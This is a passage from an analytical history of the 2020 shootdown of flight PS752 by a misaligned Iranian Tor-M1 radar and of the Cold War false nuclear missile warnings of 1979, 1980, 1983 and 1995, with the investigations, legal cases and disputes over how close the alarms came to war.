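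According to Iran's final report, military planners had rated the risk of misidentification as "very high" for airliners crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on four air routes in the west of the country and "low" for departures from Tehran's international airport. Controllers stopped using the western routes at about 05:15. The airport stayed open, and the only precaution for its departures was a rule, in force from about 04:00, that the military had to clear each flight before it started its engines. The planners seem to have judged the risk by where American aircraft might appear. The Government of Canada called the "low" rating severely flawed because the missile units near the airport were also a danger.

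Iran gave airlines no warning. At 03:40 the American aviation regulator banned US carriers from Iranian airspace, citing the potential for "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on the regulator's distribution list. Nine flights left the airport before PS752 that morning, eight of them after the missile attack on Iraq.

PS752 should have left at 05:15, but it was too heavy and the airline had to unload some luggage. Iran's military cleared the flight at about 05:55, and it took off at 06:12. A different part of the armed forces shot it down about 20 minutes after the clearance.

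### A bearing 105 degrees out

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made tracked vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and usually has a crew of three or four. Its radar measures an object's direction relative to the vehicle, and the system uses the vehicle's heading to convert this into a compass bearing. If the crew sets north incorrectly, every bearing on the display is wrong by the same angle.

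Iran's factual report gave the error as 107 degrees and the final report gave 105. Janes (2020) noticed that the factual report's text gave the airliner's false course as 52 degrees, while its map gave 56. The bearings in the text imply an error of 107 degrees and the courses imply 103, so the final figure is halfway between the two.

Compass directions run clockwise from north. When the operator detected the airliner, it was really on a bearing of 143 degrees from him, which is south-east, and flying a course of 309 degrees, which is north-west. Adding 105 degrees to both gives what the display would have shown:

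- Bearing: 143 + 105 = 248 degrees
- Course: 309 + 105 = 414, and 414 − 360 = 54 degrees

| | Real aircraft | Display with a 105-degree error |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the missile unit | 143° (south-east, towards the airport) | 248° (west-south-west, towards Iraq) |
| Course | 309° (north-west) | 54° (north-east, towards Tehran) |
| Angle between its course and a direct line to the unit | 14° | 14° |
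| Distance, speed and height | correct | unchanged |

If the aircraft was 20 kilometres away, it was 12 kilometres east and 16 kilometres south of the unit. The display would have placed it 18.5 kilometres west and 7.5 kilometres south, about 32 kilometres from its real position.

The airliner was flying roughly towards the missile unit, but the error made it seem to come from a different direction. An aircraft climbing away from an airport along the usual departure path is almost certainly an airliner, whereas an object coming from the direction of Iraq was much more alarming on a night when commanders had repeatedly warned of cruise missiles.

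Missile experts told the Canadian team that a misalignment that changed the aircraft's apparent bearing should not have affected its apparent speed or climb, and an incoming cruise missile would not normally be climbing. The team did not know how precisely this vehicle displayed height, so it could not tell how obvious the climb would have been.

### Forty-three seconds

According to Iran's final report, the operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56, tried to report it to his command at 06:14:19 and fired at 06:14:39. Hajizadeh told the public that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, but by these times he had 43 seconds, the last 20 of them without an answer from his superiors. The times may be off by about three seconds, which is too little to explain the difference.

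Experts consulted by the Canadian team said the main screen on such systems typically shows an unidentified object as an icon, with rings to mark its distance. The strength of the radar echo might have given some idea of the object's size, but the experts were unsure whether the operator could easily use this information.

The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets are known to send queries on a different radio band from the one civilian transponders use, so the transponder might not have answered a query from the Tor. The Canadians could not establish whether this vehicle had an IFF set or, if it did, whether the crew had switched it on. The Tor also has a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although other lights near the horizon could have interfered.

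Some armies with older missile systems mark civilian air lanes on their radar displays by hand. That check would probably have failed here, or even made things worse, because the false bearing would have put the airliner outside its lane. The operator needed evidence that did not depend on the vehicle's north alignment, such as the airliner's climb, the camera picture or a track from another radar.

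The first missile's warhead exploded near the aircraft at about 06:14:56, stopping the aircraft's transponder signals. The operator's radar was still tracking the target, and he fired again at 06:15:09, 30 seconds after the first launch. The Canadian team described this as a "shoot-look-shoot" approach, in which the crew checks the result before firing again. The 13 seconds between the explosion and the second launch were also a chance to question the identification, but without the transponder signals, even a compatible IFF set would have received no civilian reply.

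Missile experts told the Canadians that the operator could probably have stopped the second missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance, but he seems not to have done so. Video suggests that the missile exploded, but neither government could determine what damage it did. The airliner turned back towards the airport, caught fire and crashed at 06:18:23.

### No answer from the command centre

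Under the Guards' procedure, the operator in the missile vehicle had to identify a target and report it, and a Coordination Center had to confirm it and order him to fire. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, an operator who could not contact the Center was not authorised to fire.

Iran's investigators say the operator sent his report but the centre never received it. They found no trace of it in the centre's recordings, which would be expected whether the network dropped the message or he never sent it. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had sent it.

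Hajizadeh suggested that an overloaded network or enemy jamming had blocked the call. Tehran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of a cyberattack or network disruption, and the Canadians found no evidence of jamming. The Canadians thought it more likely that the alert had produced more traffic than the network or the staff at the centre could handle. They also pointed out that an outage should have affected other missile units, but Iran has never said that it did.

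An overload would be especially troubling because a high alert makes crews see more threats and ask for advice more often, and the extra questions slow down the answers. Iran has not explained whether the unit had a backup line.

The rule also depended on the operator obeying it, since he was evidently able to launch without the centre's consent. A lock that required a code from headquarters would have saved PS752. But it would also let an enemy disarm every battery by cutting its communications, and attackers usually try to destroy air-defence batteries first. The Canadian team noted that this puts crews under intense psychological pressure. A crew that believes a missile is coming has a strong reason to break a rule that requires it to wait, so an armed force that relies on such a rule has to train crews for lost communications as well as for normal contact. Iran has published nothing about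 this operator's training. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the Tor.

The centre should have been able to correct the operator. Iran says a joint civil-military office was receiving civilian radar data on PS752 and had its flight plan. Anyone who compared that data with the operator's display would have seen the same airliner at two different positions. Iran has not said whether the data reached the missile unit or its immediate commanders.

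### What rests on Iran's word

Iran's conduct after the crash gave other governments reason to distrust its explanation. The pilot of another airliner told Tehran's control tower that he had seen missiles, yet for three days Iranian officials blamed an engine fire or a technical fault and dismissed reports of a missile as "psychological warfare". Bulldozers cleared the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. Iran admitted the shootdown only after Canada and others had publicly blamed a missile and videos had appeared online.

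| Claim | Evidence from outside Iran's government | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A Tor-M1 fired two missiles about 30 seconds apart | security-camera video, photographs of debris | established |
| PS752 followed a normal route | flight-tracking data, similar earlier flights | established |
| The operator took it for an enemy target | Canada found nothing that contradicts this | likely |
| The radar was 105 degrees out | consistent with the vehicle's specifications | likely, but only Iran holds the records |
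| He fired without permission | Canada found nothing that contradicts this | plausible |
| His message failed to get through | none | unknown |
| The unit was on standby until 06:07 | none | doubtful |

Iran's final report says that the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, lost its alignment and left it on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would sit inactive for over an hour. Its experts added that such a short move does not normally require a crew to realign the system.

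They thought the unit had probably been running for about six hours. If so, the false display could have made up to nine earlier departures appear to come from the direction of Iraq, and the operator's commanders very likely missed several chances to notice the misalignment. Even if the misalignment began at 04:54, four airliners took off after that and before PS752 did.

Canada's version does not explain why nobody fired at those aircraft. Perhaps the operator asked about them and the centre told him they were civilian. If so, the broken link explains why he fired at PS752 and not at them, since the misalignment had been there all along. Iran's version offers a simpler explanation, that PS752 was the first flight to depart after the unit became active. By that account, PS752 would have survived if it had taken off on time at 05:15. FlightGlobal noted that Iran's investigators do not appear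 to have explored the effect of the delay.

After the July 2020 report, a Ukrainian official told AFP that Iran's explanation was "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story too often, according to SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*. The airline rejected Iran's suggestion that it should have followed events on social media and acted on them.

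Some relatives of the victims suspect that Iran's leaders kept the airspace open for reasons they have not admitted, such as fear of an economic panic. The Canadian team could neither confirm this nor rule it out, but it rejected a claim that officials had removed passengers before a planned attack. The families' association also accuses Iran's accident investigators of breaching international regulations (PS752 Justice, 2023).

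Canada concluded that the operator meant to fire but probably did not know his target was an airliner, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack. Canada is not neutral, since it lost 55 citizens and is pursuing Iran in court, which makes its agreement with Iran on the central point more convincing. However, outsiders cannot check its classified evidence.

### Why the fighting did not resume

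Iran shot down the airliner four hours after its missile attack, when both countries were ready to fight, yet neither struck the other again in that crisis. This was most likely because the missiles fired at the airliner hit nothing American, so the United States had no loss of its own to avenge, and Iran had no American attack to answer. Most of the dead were Iranians and Canadians, many of them citizens of both countries.

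Both governments also had a reason to stop. Iran's missiles had killed no Americans, its foreign minister had said the attack was concluded, and President Donald Trump said later that day that Iran appeared to be standing down. The foreign minister later blamed "US adventurism" for the crisis in which the error occurred, but did not accuse the United States of bringing down the aircraft.

If Iran's leaders had shared the operator's mistake and believed that cruise missiles were reaching Tehran, they might have ordered another attack on American bases. The Canadian team thought that some senior Guards officers almost certainly knew at once that their own missiles had brought down PS752. Hajizadeh admitted that he had learned of a hit on a target over Tehran, but said that he "had no permission to say anything to anyone" until officials had assessed the situation.

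Iran's three days of denial did not restart the fighting, but they could have been disastrous if the operator had hit an American aircraft. A government can follow Schelling's advice to admit an accident quickly only if it knows what its forces have done and is willing to tell its opponent. Iran's armed forces knew at least part of what had happened within hours and kept it from the public.

### Trials and international claims

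In April 2023, an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces, including a commander, to prison. Canada and its partners called the proceedings "sham trials" that lacked impartiality and transparency, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Canada-led Group Denounces ‘Sham Trials’ of Iranian Troops in Ukraine Jet Downing*.

In December 2022, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom asked Iran to accept arbitration, and their ministers said in the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement from the International Coordination and Response Group for the victims* (2022) that members of the Guards had launched the missiles "unlawfully and intentionally". In July 2023, the four countries filed their *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023) against Iran at the International Court of Justice under a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation.

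The word "intentionally" matters because the treaty's main offences require intent. If the case goes ahead, judges may have to decide whether a mistaken but deliberate shot qualifies. Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction on 16 January 2025, according to an order of the International Court of Justice (2025). A year later the court had not scheduled hearings on the objections, according to Particle.news' *Canada Marks Six Years Since PS752 With Renewed Push for Accountability*.

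The same four states opened a second case in January 2024 before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. The council decided in March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (2025), describing the shootdown as an error made during a heightened alert. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that the four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026. In January 2026 the British government complained in the FCDO's *Flight PS752* that Iran still refused to take full legal responsibility.

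Families have also won judgments in Canada. In 2022 a court awarded more than $80 million to the relatives of six victims, and Iran responded by suing Canada for violating its state immunity, according to TRENDS MENA. Ontario's highest court has upheld a ruling that Ukraine International Airlines must pay full compensation, although Iran had never warned the airline of the danger.

International rules had put Iran in charge of investigating the downing of an aircraft that its own forces had shot down. After six years of campaigning by the families, the UN agency's council amended those rules to address conflicts of interest, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*.

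## False missile warnings in the Cold War: 1979, 1980 and 1983

The operator who fired at PS752 had one misaligned radar and could not reach anyone who might have corrected him. The officers who watched for nuclear missiles during the Cold War had satellites, several types of radar and direct lines between their command posts, but they still received false alarms. American computers displayed large Soviet missile attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five missiles were approaching from the United States. Neither country launched missiles in response, but people who have studied the alarms disagree about how close either came to doing so.

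### Satellites, radars and command posts

After the June 1980 alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described a network centred on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the sensor data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

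A real attack would have shown up in stages. Satellites would detect the infrared glow of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Radars would then detect the missiles, within minutes for those fired from submarines and several minutes later for intercontinental ones. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched missile would arrive sooner and might destroy the radars and command posts, so officers could not count on the whole warning system surviving for long.

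Missile-warning officers call this cross-check dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack. It is useful because different things cause false alarms in different sensors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. In October 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. An infrared satellite would have detected no launch, but the United States had none in service yet. Officers did have one good reason to doubt the warning, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022).

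The rule protects against a misleading sensor reading. It protects less against a fault in the computers that combine the sensors' reports, because a false message can appear to come from any or all of the sensors. The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both began in NORAD's computers. Officers could tell that the alarms were false because the satellites and the new Pave Paws radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

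### How often the alarm went off

When something suspicious appeared, the command posts held a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months.

| Type of conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | duty officers | 78 | 69 |
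| Threat assessment | senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | the president as well | 0 | 0 |

There were almost seven routine conferences a day. They dealt with real physical events, such as heat sources that resembled a rocket motor, or with sensor changes that might produce odd readings. Possible threats to North America came up about every four days, and none of the 147 was an attack. Designers could have made the sensors less sensitive, but then the system might have missed a real launch.

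These counts leave out errors in the computers and communications equipment. NORAD officials thought such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the computer errors of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a spent rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

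The March 1980 warning followed a real launch, in which Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The warning system calculated that one of them might be heading for North America. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that it might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

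GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but this is probably wrong. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below the level of such a conference.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie showed a massive Soviet strike on American nuclear forces and their command system. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares this alarm with the later American, Soviet and Russian ones.

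Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote President Jimmy Carter a detailed explanation of the 1979 false alarm. Odom (1979) forwarded it in *NORAD False Alarm*, commenting that Carter should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record". According to Brown, a test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, and the system had automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass attack, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

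Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies that ruled out a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Both the radars and the satellites were working normally. Brown wrote that the conference correctly judged the threat to be false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

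At least ten fighters took off in those few minutes. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, but neither Carter nor Brown was on board. Forden adds that launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on "full alert". Brown told Carter that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in playing the incident down, but he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could easily have asked others. The two accounts may describe the same events, since warning missile crews is different from ordering them to a higher alert level.

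Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat the story, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Technicians were testing NORAD's new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

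The technicians were testing on the live system because they had no separate test computer. NORAD had asked for one before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

Brown assured Carter that the error could not happen again, because nobody would be allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. By early March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) described two more false events at NORAD, at least one of them during verification testing. NORAD later made a better repair by building a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which began work in September 1980. The Pentagon also reviewed its rules for launching fighters, and the fighters stayed on the ground during the next alarms.

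### June 1980: the line test that looked like an attack

On 28 May 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and one at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone could act on them, and NORAD began looking for a fault.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number began to rise, and soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller at SAC nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start their engines, as his instructions required upon any indication of a missile attack. The screen then cleared, and SAC told the crews to switch off their engines but stay on board.

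The false numbers returned six minutes after the first display, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards another 220 that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference and, ten minutes later, raised it to a threat assessment conference.

The higher conference set off other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. In Washington, the crew of the president's command aircraft had taxied into position for take-off, but the officer in charge told them to wait there. NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

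| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed between posts.

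That makes it hard to explain why the incident lasted half an hour. The senators were told that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the higher conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified documents, calls this explanation "way too generous", because NORAD had called the data false at 2:40, nine minutes before the conference. It argues that the officers followed their checklists over their own judgement. They could see the raw sensor data but kept giving weight to a screen full of random numbers, and an AI-generated screen might be even harder to dismiss.

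The false missile counts came from a message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to test the connection. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that assembled the messages, it began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200.

NORAD's screen received its data by a different route and stayed correct throughout. This helped its officers reject the alarm, but it also kept them from seeing what their computer was sending to everyone else. Some of the false messages listed the intercontinental missile-warning radars as their source. Because those radars sent data only to NORAD, SAC could not check the messages against the radar data. It could only check whether the satellites had detected a launch.

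The chip doesn't fully explain the false warnings, because replacing zeros with 2s should not produce counts of 9,000 missiles, or 6. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Several laboratories had examined the chip and ruled out tarnish as the cause.

The fault returned once, on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to try to reproduce it. Engineers had installed a program to catch the false messages, but it missed them. SAC's crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false data. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Pentagon ended its conference after about two minutes. SAC ended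 its alert 13 minutes later.

In a memo to Carter the next day, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown called the situation "very serious". He wanted to prevent more false alarms, but he was also determined that people who had seen several of them should not ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater worried that, although the officers had dealt well with stray data, they might not have recognised a real attack that began a few minutes later, while they were still looking for the fault.

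NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Its engineers then added error-checking codes, a display of outgoing messages, and an alarm that sounded whenever one of those messages reported missiles. They also changed the line test so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. The command posts kept a secure telephone line open between them, an arrangement called "Voice Tell" that appears in the fact sheet Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

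According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC also changed its instructions so that it would no longer send crews to their aircraft until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or the direct sensor data supported it. This was probably the most valuable fix, because it would also work against unforeseen computer faults.

Investigators disagreed about the deeper causes. Hart and Goldwater complained that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which they said guaranteed that the warning computers would be out of date. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, which it attributed to errors in procedure and software design. It blamed the system's wider problems on scattered management and an order to use standard military computers that were inadequate for NORAD. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment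 System* (1985) reported that the system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post had yet to receive an uninterruptible power supply.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member and later defense secretary, told it in his 1996 memoir and attributed it to Brzezinski. In the story, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning and says the Soviet Union has launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asks him to confirm the launch and make sure SAC is getting its planes into the air. Odom calls back and says there are 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski plans to call Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems have reported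 no launches.

In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979. UPI (2019) also reported that analysts were watching that day's alarm at three in the morning. But Forden wrote that the alarm began shortly before nine, when Brzezinski was presumably awake. Kimball changed the date of the call to 3 June 1980 after the Archive published more documents in 2020.

June fits better in other ways. The alarm began before 3 a.m., the screens showed 200 and later 2,020 missiles, and SAC did prepare its bombers. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night and described it as "Eerie".

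The June date does not fit perfectly, however, because in Gates's version the cause was an exercise tape, which caused the November alarm. Kimball's corrected article also gives the June date but gives the simulation software as the cause. Odom had also received a real call at four in the morning about a single missile in October 1979. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined two or three incidents into one.

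The date affects how dangerous the story sounds. On 3 June the officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. If Brzezinski was about to tell Carter that 2,200 missiles were coming, he believed in an attack that those officers had already ruled out. Brzezinski could not order a launch, but Gates says he was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and Carter would have had only three to seven minutes to decide. Doubts can disappear as a report moves up a chain of command, as they did on the Vincennes. The only evidence that this happened in 1980 is Gates's memoir, which relays Brzezinski's recollection.

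### 26 September 1983: sunlight on the clouds

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were much worse by 1983. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, had already ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the error partly to Soviet radar operators, who had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft but lost it when it crossed paths with the airliner, and tracked the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported that his target had flashing lights, but this did not make his controllers reconsider.

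The missile alarm came less than four weeks later, shortly after midnight in Moscow, from a network of satellites called Oko ("Eye"). American satellites looked down on the whole Earth, but Oko's designers had tried hard to avoid false alarms by having its satellites watch the American missile fields from a glancing angle, at the edge of the planet. From that angle, a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space, while light from clouds and snow would have to pass through a great deal of air to reach the sensor.

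According to Forden, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up that night so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. The system had entered service only the year before, and this may have been the first such alignment. The Soviet investigation also blamed sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow. A siren sounded, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile and then four more, and rated the warning's reliability at the highest level. Chatham House estimates that Petrov had perhaps 8 to 15 minutes to check the warning.

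Petrov first compared the warning with data from other satellites, which agreed with it. This was weaker support than it seems, because the satellites all detected the same kind of light and could all make the same mistake. It is also unclear why the others would have agreed if the false alarm depended on the exact position of one satellite, and Petrov may have misremembered this detail. He then sought visual confirmation, but the weather was too poor. He also had no radar evidence of missiles, but this proved little in the first minutes because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

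Petrov decided that the alarm was false. In interviews over many years he gave several reasons, which are not equally good.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was the number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. Five missiles from a single base did not fit that description, and would have left the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. But this reasoning would have failed against the American test data of 1979, which simulated the kind of attack that everyone expected. Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own. Soviet leaders of the time also feared a surprise strike that would kill them before they could respond, and a few missiles might have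 been enough to do that.

Petrov had stronger grounds for doubting the equipment. The Soviet military had rushed Oko into service, and historians cited by Chatham House count 12 Oko satellites that had already failed. Petrov was an engineer and had spent weeks removing faults from the main computer. He found the high reliability grade suspicious because he did not think it could be justified in those conditions.

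Petrov also mentioned "a funny feeling" in his gut, and he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. If the odds were even, the decision depended on what would happen if he was wrong. If he had dismissed a real attack, his superiors would have lost some minutes, but radars would have detected the missiles before they landed. If he had confirmed a false one, he might have started preparations for a launch that he could not stop. He could not be sure until about 23 minutes after the alarm, when the missiles should have hit.

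### Who stood above Petrov

Petrov could not launch missiles. He reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, and the General Staff would have consulted Andropov about retaliation.

Petrov may not have controlled what his superiors knew. Chatham House cites several specialists, including Forden, who think the satellites' warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. In that case, his task was to advise officers who had already received the alarm. Forden, Kimball and Sweeney write that he refused to pass the warning on. Chatham House says he reported it to his superiors as a false alarm, which fits better with his duty to inform them.

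Chatham House also says Soviet policy is believed to have been to launch under attack rather than on the first warning. If so, the General Staff would probably have wanted more evidence than a new satellite system's report of five missiles. Neither Forden nor Chatham House describes Soviet forces going on alert that night.

These points make it less likely that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, but his judgement still mattered. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command, which unlocked the system for a launch order. Petrov was sure that nobody would have contradicted him. He was on duty only because one of his colleagues was ill, and he believed that any of them would have reported the warning as a real attack.

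Most of what outsiders know about that night comes from Petrov. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so nobody can check his account against a full official record. The first details appeared in the 1990s in a retired general's memoirs.

The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same point on the Earth. According to Forden, it apparently did this to get a second view of the missile fields, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflected sunlight. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then interrogated him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. He thought a medal would have embarrassed the scientists who had built the system at enormous cost, because someone would have had to take the blame.

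### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a real rocket and misread what it was doing. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights, and it climbed to nearly 930 miles. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and on radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

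Norway had informed its neighbours by letter, but it is not known whether the letter reached the right people in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the portable system that links Russia's president to his military advisers. Forden writes that Russia was briefly ready to launch a full-scale attack. Chatham House is more cautious, because nobody has established whether Yeltsin became involved before the rocket came down.

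Forden also gives a reason to doubt his own more dramatic description. Russian satellites, a second kind of sensor, were watching the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown that no mass attack was following. The satellites could not rule out a single missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

The Clinton administration later proposed a joint centre where Americans and Russians would share warning data. Forden thinks this would have done little in 1995 beyond helping Norway's notice arrive. Russian officers would not trust American data during an apparent American attack, when it mattered most.

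### How near these alarms came to war

After the American false alarm of 3 June 1980, the Soviet state news agency TASS declared that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, according to the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1980). Hart and Goldwater thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a more recent defender of American nuclear policy, uses their findings to argue that critics exaggerate the danger.

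The senators' case is strong for the nights they examined. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from an attack and is easy to reverse. Many steps remained before the crews could fly a nuclear mission, and senior leaders controlled all of them. The conference that would bring in the president had never been convened.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, worries more that the same errors might have coincided with a Soviet missile test or an intense political crisis. Officers might then have launched the bombers or done something worse. Such a coincidence was plausible, since NORAD's false events and the unusual Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands came little more than a week apart in March 1980. Sagan also thinks that officials kept blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of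 the system badly.

In the late 1970s the United States adopted an option to launch its missiles while under attack. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that this weakened an older safeguard, under which leaders would wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. A false alarm that lasts six minutes is much more dangerous if a government plans to decide within ten minutes whether to launch.

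Each government's reaction to the other's alarms could have added to the danger. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the alarm while it was happening. The Carter administration took almost three weeks to reply, and then called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, considered the reply "gratuitously insulting" and was disturbed by officials' complacency about false alarms.

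The two governments had a hotline, the kind of link Schelling wanted for explaining accidents, and in 1976 they signed a secret protocol updating the hotline agreement. Chatham House notes that the Soviet Union did not use the hotline in September 1983. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off, raise their own alert and start a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

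## USS Gettysburg and its own aircraft, 2024

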